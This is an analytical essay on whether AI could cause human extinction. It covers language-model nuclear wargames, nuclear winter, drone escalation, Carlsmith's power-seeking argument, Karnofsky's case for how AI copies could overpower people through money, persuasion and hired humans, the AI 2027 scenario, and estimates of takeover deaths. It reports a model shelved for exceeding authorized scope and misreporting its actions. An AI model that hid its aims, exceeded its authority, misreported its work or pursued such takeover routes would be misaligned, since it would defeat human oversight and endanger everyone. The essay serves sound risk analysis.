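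Few governments want to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and senior American defence officials have ruled it out. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of these decisions. Some analysts also doubt that there is enough reliable data to train an AI to find nuclear targets such as mobile launchers.

Such promises don't address the other five. A leader with full control over the launch order could still give it because of a false alarm, a forged message or a ten-minute deadline. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of the six is, and notes that nobody can reliably calculate the chance of nuclear war, with or without AI, because an all-out nuclear war has never happened. It also notes that adding automatic safeguards to a complicated system sometimes makes accidents more likely, because operators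 understand the system less well and trust it too much.

### Language models as national leaders

Leaders who keep control may still ask AI for advice, and several researchers have tested what advice it would give. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, there was a small chance on every turn that a more violent action would replace the chosen one.

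At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games, which totaled 329 turns. Players threatened strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland in 76% of games. No player ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

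All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Twice, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into the maximum one. The third time, Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time.

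The 95% figure is hard to apply to the real world. Payne ran only 21 games, with invented countries, a winner in every game and no human players for comparison. The scenarios encouraged boldness, for example by describing a rising power's opportunity as one that might not come again. The stories varied along with the deadlines and might explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's play.

The results of a much larger test are more reassuring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of versions of 151 nuclear policy scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 2% of answers.

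Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If a player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47%

So a low rate of bad advice can add up to a high chance of disaster over a long crisis. The rest of the gap, from 47% to 95%, probably comes from the game being competitive and players responding to each other's escalation.

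The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the question could affect whether a model recommended a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Instructing it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

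One of those five was GPT-5.2, which launched in at least 93% of runs, although it seldom used nuclear weapons in Payne's games without a deadline. Touchent had presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Results like these depend on the set-up at least as much as on the model. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested eight more recent models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt stressed coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation, although escalation in this study meant steps such as economic pressure and leaving the alliance.

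The experiments are fair evidence that a government should not let current models make or steer nuclear decisions, though Payne notes that nobody proposes this. They are weak evidence about how likely a war is, since nobody knows how much weight a frightened president would give to a chatbot's advice, and they provide no evidence about whether anyone would survive one.

### Who would survive a nuclear winter?

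The explosions and fallout of a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million in the target countries alone. Famine could kill many more. Soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and would block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail from cold and lack of light.

The best-known recent estimates come from Xia, Robock and colleagues, who combined models of climate, crops and fisheries in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their smallest war, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons and produce 5 million tonnes of soot. The world's food calories fall by about 7% on average over five years, and about 250 million people starve. In a larger war between the same countries, which produces 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people starve. A war between the United States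 and Russia produces 150 million tonnes. Food production falls by about 90% within three or four years, and more than 5 billion people die. In 2025 Shi and colleagues found that a war of roughly that size would cut maize production by about 80%.

Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires after a regional war and found much less soot reaching the upper atmosphere, too little for a nuclear winter. A review by the US National Academies in 2025 found large uncertainties at every step, from how many weapons countries would use to how farmers would respond.

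Even the worst of these estimates leaves a great many people alive. Farmers grow nearly 6,000 calories a day for each person, if one counts the grain that goes to animals and fuel. A tenth of that is 600, and a person needs about 2,100. If survivors ate the crops themselves and shared them well, the number they could feed would be:

8,200,000,000 × 600 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 2.3 billion

In practice people would share food badly, and fighting and disease would add to the deaths. But the famine would be less severe in some places. The cooling would be milder in much of the southern hemisphere, and Xia and colleagues' model shows Australia and New Zealand still able to feed their own people. The soot would clear over about a decade. Maas and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that humanity might survive a war that killed more than 90%, or even 99.99%, of people, much as RAND concluded. They also report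 the counter-argument that such a war could weaken humanity so much that it died out more slowly afterward.

All six routes in the previous list make a nuclear war more likely, but none of them would increase the soot a war produces, so the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone, if one happened, stays about the same. That chance would rise if states responded to AI-driven rivalry by building far larger arsenals, or if something hunted down the survivors.

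### A war that nobody can stop

Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which machines keep a war going after people would have ended it. Robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, so countries depend less on trade with each other and have less to lose by fighting. Armies replace soldiers with drones, which people operate at first, but AI takes control as the fleets grow to tens of millions.

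Governments then start to program their red lines into the drones. During negotiations, a leader may tighten these rules to look tough. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet attacks immediately and with somewhat too much force, which crosses another line and triggers a bigger response. Leaders struggle to reverse the process and fear looking weak. The machines keep fighting as people die out, until a global war has killed almost everyone.

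Automated weapons could plausibly escalate a conflict. Suppose each side responds to an attack with one that is 50% larger. After ten rounds, the attacks are 58 times as large as the first. If each response is instead 10% smaller than the attack that provoked it, they shrink to about a third of the original size. Programming the weapons to respond slightly too aggressively is therefore enough to cause escalation, and at machine speed ten rounds might take minutes. Something similar happened in the American stock market in May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out and then restore most of a trillion dollars in about half an hour. Exchanges now have rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

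Nothing can halt rival armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading, but the armies could agree on limits or keep a way to recall their drones. In the story they do neither, mainly because of practical difficulty and pride. Pride explains the first hours of a war well, but it becomes a poor explanation once a government's own citizens are dying and it has worse problems than looking weak.

The weakest step in the story, though, is from a war that nobody can stop to the deaths of almost all humans. The drones are meant to defend territory against another country's forces, and two fleets that do this well will mostly destroy each other. Their orders don't direct them to attack people in neutral countries, or people who have fled into the hills and threaten no border. For the war to kill nearly everyone, the fleets would have to treat civilians everywhere as targets, or the fighting would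 have to set off something else, such as a nuclear winter. The story explains neither. It also has only "almost all humans" die, so some people survive.

### What these wars would need from society

States choose to build both nuclear weapons and drones because they are rivals, and they raise taxes to pay the engineers. Their rivalry also makes it hard to agree on limits, as the Geneva conference showed. Once built, the two kinds of weapon depend on society in very different ways.

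A nuclear arsenal depends on society mainly before it is used. Thousands of people have to maintain the missiles and replace warhead parts that decay, but once the missiles are launched, nobody has to do anything else. Wind spreads the soot, and crops fail whether or not a government still exists. In this respect, nuclear war resembles the deliberate warming that worried RAND. But the harm from nuclear war fades within about a decade and is uneven enough to leave survivors.

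Drones could in principle find those survivors, but only while the drones' bases and supply lines lasted. Combining drones with nuclear weapons wouldn't remove this limit, because a nuclear war would destroy many of the factories, ports and power stations that the drones relied on. As with a pandemic, a state would also have little reason to hunt down distant strangers.

An automated industry could remove the need for human workers, and Critch and Tsimerman assume one in their scenario where machines keep fighting without people. Such an industry would have to include mines and chip plants as well as final assembly lines, and survive the war. Until machines can build and supply themselves in this way, those fighting a war of extermination would run short of parts as the workers who make them died.

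## Could an AI bring about extinction on its own initiative?

In most of the pathways described so far, a terrorist, a general or a government decides to do harm, and AI makes the harm easier or greater. In an AI takeover, the AI acts on an aim of its own, and the people who build it may be trying hard to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who proposes this pathway therefore has to explain where the aim would come from, how software could overpower eight billion people, and why it would then kill them.

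### The argument for takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to plan realistically, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business, military strategy or persuasion. He gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

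| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
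| The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first five premises describe an AI takeover, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be. None of them refers to anyone dying, so someone who accepts all six still needs a further argument to conclude that humans would go extinct.

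The first two premises are much easier to accept now than they were in 2022. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and Scribner quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

The third premise is about an AI's goals, which developers don't write into it. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and several different goals could produce the same good behaviour. An AI might behave the same way during training whether its goal is to help people, to make people think it is helping, or to get a high score. These goals would lead to different behaviour once the AI had an opportunity that never came up in training, and by then people might be relying on it.

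The fourth premise depends on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to maximize a company's profits would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could finish the job if someone switched it off. But this doesn't mean that either would try to take over the world. A takeover would be little help to an AI whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday. Even an ambitious AI would have to compare a takeover with what it could get by cooperating. If it values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at zero, it should try only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of success. People can therefore make takeover less attractive by rewarding AI systems for cooperating, as well as by making success less likely.

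The fifth premise is that people fail to stop it. Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not prevent the worst outcome, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods will almost certainly kill everybody. They think training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody chose. They compare training to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. They also think developers would get only one try, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

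The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect surprises, but developers can inspect and correct their results, and evolution had no such process. Whether developers get only one try depends on how suddenly AI improves. If weaker systems misbehave first, people can practise on them, although methods that work on a weak system could fail on one clever enough to recognize a test. The book makes a stronger case that developers can't be confident in the outcome than that extinction is nearly certain. If nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, it is hard to be sure that the AI won't care about people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that very few of the goals an AI might have would be best satisfied by a world with living humans in it.

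### What existing systems have done

The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Scribner notes that to do so, AI would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Several generations of models have been released since the report, so its conclusion is now less reassuring.

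In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the next month. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope people had authorized and the other of how it reported its actions. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

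Some AI agents have also done harm outside the laboratory. Scribner links to recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously, including a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website.

Both test results are relevant because an AI that was trying to take over would exceed its authority and hide the fact. But the results also fit a much more mundane explanation. Training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and a model that ignores an inconvenient restriction or glosses over a failure will often appear to have finished. Such a model need not have a goal that lasts beyond the task, whereas AI systems would have to pursue an aim for months, probably across many copies, to take over.

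Even if the duller explanation is right, an AI could be dangerous without craving power. If it treated human restrictions as obstacles to its task, and its tasks became large enough, it might seize resources for the same reason that a weaker model edits a file it was told to leave alone. The incidents mainly support Carlsmith's third premise, that unwanted behaviour is hard to train away. They aren't good evidence that AI systems want people dead.

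The cancelled release is also an example of resistance working. OpenAI found the problem, gave up a planned product, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's tests could catch only behaviour that the model showed during testing.

### How software could overpower people

AI might not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win by outnumbering us, even if they could do only what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer.

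His reasoning starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore own enough computers to run a great many copies. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ basic operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, then, with about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the same amount of computing could run:

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 310 million copies for a year

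Karnofsky himself estimates several hundred million copies. That is more than 1,000 times the number of employees at Google or Intel, more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to think well, there would be about 31 million of them, which is still a lot of scientists and engineers but too few to rival the human workforce. A remote worker also can't dig a mine or guard a building. Karnofsky deliberately leaves out motive. He asks readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together against them, and then asks who would win.

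Karnofsky's answer to people who expect a balance of power also depends heavily on that assumption. They point out that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system should be able to dominate. Karnofsky replies that if the AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate with each other, the outcome depends on the strength of all the AIs against all the humans. This is right if they do coordinate, but systems whose goals also differ from each other's might distrust each other as much as they distrust people, and one of them might do better by exposing a plot than by joining it.

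Karnofsky answers the objection that AI has no body by asking readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. Most of us would worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything here. They would have roughly four ways to affect the physical world, all through human society.

| Channel | What an AI could get from it | Which part of society it would need |
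|---|---|---|
| Money | Computers, property and services | Customers, banks and working markets |
| Persuasion | Allies, permission and time | People who listen and have something to give |
| Hired people | Physical work and legal ownership | Workers who want the pay |
| Connected machines | Robots, vehicles and weapons | The people who build, connect and repair them |

An AI might not have to work hard to gain the power to cause extinction. Karnofsky expects people to make AI systems numerous and give them control of robots and weapons because doing so is profitable. The systems could behave well while their numbers grew and turn on people only once they could win. He thinks they would also need a place where they couldn't be shut down, which human allies could own for them or a friendly government could protect. There would probably be warning signs, but he notes that revolutions usually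 have them too and can still bring down governments.

Each contact with society also gives people a chance to notice what the AI is doing or refuse to help. The channels depend on a functioning society. Money is worthless once nobody is selling anything, so an AI that planned to kill everyone would first have to buy, build or steal whatever it needed.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

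Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published the best-known AI takeover story, AI 2027, in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its research, and each system helps design the next. One system hides its real aims, and its successor wins the trust of the company and the government. That successor secretly makes a deal with China's AI, which has different aims, and the two combine into a single system. Meanwhile, investors and workers help build special zones full of robot factories, because both countries want weapons and everyone is getting rich.

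In one of the two endings, the factories spread until people are in the way. In mid-2030 the AI releases engineered diseases in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors. The AI in this story can reach the last isolated people, which the other pathways failed to do, but only because humans have spent years helping it build an industry that no longer needs them.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI companies, called the scenario a "work of fiction". Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected more specifically in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary new technology but leaves people with roughly the defences they have today. If both sides had such technology, he argues, a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. This is a good point about a world with several independent AI systems, some of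 them loyal to people, but it has less force in the scenario, where the systems that would design and run humanity's defences are on the attacker's side.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their forecasts several times. They originally named 2027 as the most likely year for AI to write software without human help. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected this in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and that their new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity.

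They soon reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. In April 2026 their research group, the AI Futures Project, published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. It gives new median dates for the arrival of an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

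The biggest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario on this measure. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

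Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's findings concern only AI research. An AI could be superb at improving AI and still lack the data it needs to become superhuman at other things, and people who expected that obstacle have seen no evidence against it. This objection is stronger for a takeover, which requires skill at politics, logistics and fighting as well as programming. Although these dates are not forecasts of extinction, they suggest that Carlsmith's first premise, if it comes true, may do so decades before his deadline of 2070, which would leave less time to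 work on the problem described in his third premise.

### Why would an AI in power kill everyone?

A conqueror usually wants living subjects. An AI with capable robots might not need any, but that doesn't mean it would make the effort to kill them.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them while pursuing its goals. It could use the energy in plants and animals. It might also surround the Sun with machines to collect sunlight, which would freeze the Earth. Soares argues that the AI wouldn't leave us alone and mine asteroids instead, as people often suggest, because it could take both the asteroids and the Earth. It would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because they might build another superintelligence that could compete with it.

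Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Those that remain are kept mostly because some people like having them around. On this view, people will survive a takeover only if the AI likes having people around.

Christiano accepted part of this in a reply to the post, but thought the chance of billions of deaths was closer to 50% than 99%. He estimated that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could save them. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see and honouring gods they don't believe in. As for the danger of a rival, another reader pointed out that an AI civilization could easily assign several superintelligent guards to every living human.

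Soares agreed that his argument covers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. But he thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also warned that an AI with a slight interest in "something kinda like humans" might satisfy that interest with an improved imitation of humans.

### Would sparing people really cost so little?

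Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends a similar claim in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks an AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach if it kept people alive. The main drawback would be delay. An AI that wanted to expand into space would first build up industry on Earth, and it would have to build a little more slowly to avoid killing everyone with the heat and pollution. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month and thinks it would very likely be less than a year.

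A month matters so little because the AI's plans would cover billions of years. The expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later gets fewer of them. If, very roughly, everything now within reach would slip away at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would cost:

(1/12) ÷ 10,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000008, or about 8 trillionths

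A whole year would cost a tenth of a billionth. So the conclusion survives large errors in the estimate, but only for an AI that wants the galaxies and is willing to wait for them. Greenblatt describes three situations in which a slight wish to spare people would not save them:

- The AI may be impatient. If it cares only about the next ten years, a month is nearly 1% of everything it values. An impatient AI should also be less interested in a long struggle for power and more willing to make a deal with people.
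- Several AIs may be competing. If one slows down to protect people and the others don't, it could lose much of its share to them. Christiano thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- The AI may simply never get round to it. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even cheap ones, and an AI could have the same failing.

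Survival might also be grim. An AI that cared only slightly about people could let the oceans boil and keep them in a shelter, since preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving its inhabitants. Scanning their brains and keeping only digital copies would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources.

### An estimate of 25%

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, and would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The notes are mainly useful because they separate three ways people might die.

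| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The AI kills people in order to take power or keep it | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them a little because of its training, or someone else might reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it expects to meet. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for the three reasons above:

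0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

That leaves about a 30% chance that nothing protects people. He lowers this to a 25% chance that a large share of humanity dies from the expansion, because the AI might care about people much more than slightly, or might not want rapid industrial growth at all. He puts the chance that everyone does at 15%, but doesn't explain this step in detail.

The three causes add up to 24%. If one instead treats them as independent dangers that people have to survive in turn, the chance of extinction is slightly lower:

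1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. To get the average death toll, Greenblatt assumes that about 35% of people would die in the 75% of takeovers that leave survivors. That adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25 from extinction.

Greenblatt's definition of extinction, which covers the 300 years after a takeover, is broader than the usual one in one respect and narrower in another. It counts people as dead if the AI alters them beyond recognition against their will, but not if they agree to become software. He would therefore not call it extinction if an AI persuaded everyone to become software, even though no living human being would remain.

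The 25% is also conditional on a takeover. Carlsmith's first five premises have a joint probability of about 5.4%, and a quarter of that gives about a 1.4% chance of extinction. Someone who thought a takeover was 50% likely would get 12.5% from the same estimate. Much of the public disagreement about extinction by AI is therefore about whether AI will take over, and evidence such as OpenAI's test results is relevant only to that question.

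### Why others expect worse

The 85% is the most contentious number. One reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little. This reader thought that developers who managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have avoided a takeover. The reader put most of the remaining hope in trade with aliens. If 15% replaces 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%. Industrial expansion would then kill most people after the great majority of takeovers.

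No experiment can yet settle whether an AI would care enough about people to keep them alive. Today's models learn from human writing and are trained to answer people's requests, so it would be surprising if they developed no concern for people at all. But they could come to care about something slightly different, such as people's approval, which an AI might learn to get without keeping any people alive. The argument that an AI would preserve people in order to trade with aliens is much weaker, because nobody knows whether aliens exist or what they would want in a trade.

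The researcher John Clark Levin objects to a different part of the estimate. He doubts that a takeover would often kill an intermediate share of humanity, and expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so an AI willing to let that happen would have to defeat them, and would then have strong reason to kill the survivors. Human defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army protects civilians until it loses.

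Levin's overall forecast, which includes futures without any takeover, gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He also thinks an AI that turned on people might be too irrational for a calculation about galaxies to restrain it, since current models tend to defy their users after lapsing into something like delusion or malice.

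Levin's comparisons include airliner crashes, which usually kill nobody but, when anyone dies, quite often kill everyone. This comparison holds only for a danger that reaches every community on Earth at once, because passengers share a cabin and suffer the same impact. Levin's argument from resistance is better, because it explains why leaving survivors might be dangerous for an AI that had killed billions of people.

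The extermination Levin describes and the industrial expansion Greenblatt describes both come late in a takeover, when the AI already has machines that can do people's work. Before then, killing people would destroy the workforce that supplies its electricity and spare parts. Greenblatt notes that an AI might spare people for a transitional period because it needs human allies. The length of that period would depend more on how soon the AI could replace them than on its goals.

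## Could an AI keep running after the last human died?

If every human died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and factories that keep them going. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI would therefore destroy itself by killing everyone. It was responding to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second.

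AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate, and the grid has many parts that break and need replacing. Their chips last about five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, which relies at each step on only a few key companies in different parts of the world. Engineers at these companies learn much of the work on the job, and other companies have found it hard to copy what they know.

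### What would fail first

Suppose that people vanished tomorrow and left every machine switched on. AI systems would probably lose what they need in roughly this order:

| Time after people vanish | What would stop | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Many coal power stations, then much of the grid | Nobody answers alarms or balances supply with demand |
| Days | Most data centres | Backup generators run out of fuel |
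| Weeks to months | Many of the dams, wind farms and solar farms still working | Small faults build up and nobody repairs them |
| Within a year | Every nuclear power station | Reactors shut down or melt down without staff |
| Five to seven years | Any AI chips that still had power | Chips wear out |

Coal power stations would shut down early on because they need constant attention. A writer for The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, had spent many months in control rooms around the world. In the writer's experience, an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and many coal stations would probably shut down if nobody responded.

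Each station that shut down would leave the others with more demand than they could meet, and a grid that stays out of balance can collapse. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how operators in Texas had to disconnect customers in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and disabled power stations. Automatic equipment would disconnect some of the demand without operators, so parts of the grid might keep running for a while.

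Other systems also need constant work. According to NPR (2007), Alan Weisman, who wrote a book about a world without people, expects the New York subway to flood within two days. The table's date for nuclear power stations also comes from him.

All this assumes that the AI had made no preparations. One reader fairly complained that AI Impacts had not considered the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier. An AI that planned ahead could have its own solar panels, batteries and spare parts. It could also run a tenth of its chips at a time and keep the rest switched off. If unused chips hardly aged, and the AI had machines that could install them, a stock that would normally last five to seven years might last 50 to 70.

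The objection that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI is therefore strongest when the AI attacks suddenly, without preparing. Preparation could let the AI keep running for decades instead of days, but to last longer it would still have to learn to make new chips before the old ones ran out.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed that forecasters use self-sufficient AI as a milestone, because she thought "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to argue about. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

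To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, cope with their own heat and pollution, and protect themselves from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what humans know.

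Self-sufficiency on this definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might be able to run power stations through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they died, the power might fail before it could build the robots. Cotra also expects a period when robots and AI systems do most of the work and nobody can tell whether they could manage without the few people left.

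Cotra argues that AI systems would have to reach this milestone before they killed the last human, and RAND similarly lists operating without human maintainers as a requirement. But Cotra's milestone is somewhat stricter than necessary. An AI only has to outlast the last survivors to hunt them down. To keep running afterwards, it needs enough robots and supplies to build the missing industries before its stocks run out. An AI with a 50-year supply of chips could start well short of self-sufficiency, though it would risk failing to learn the rest in time.

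### Ten years or fifty?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about when, if ever, AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in January she had written that it might happen within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

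Neither forecast comes from a detailed model. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. Lee reasons from robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches at a university, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but such robots still aren't everywhere. Ten years ago, software at the self-driving taxi company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take.

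Cotra and Lee disagree most basically about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, and factories are already making tens of thousands a year. Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that robots lack the sensors even to collect the data they would need to learn such skills. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that a robot could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar because their cameras see less well than eyes.

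Lee doesn't think robots' clumsy hands would be an insurmountable problem, because if robots were cheap and reliable enough, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about durability. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Robots that break down often could still sustain themselves if repairs took little enough work. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, the robots spend a fifth of their working time on repairs and have the rest free. If each repair takes 120 hours, they can't keep up, and the number of working robots falls however many there were at the start.

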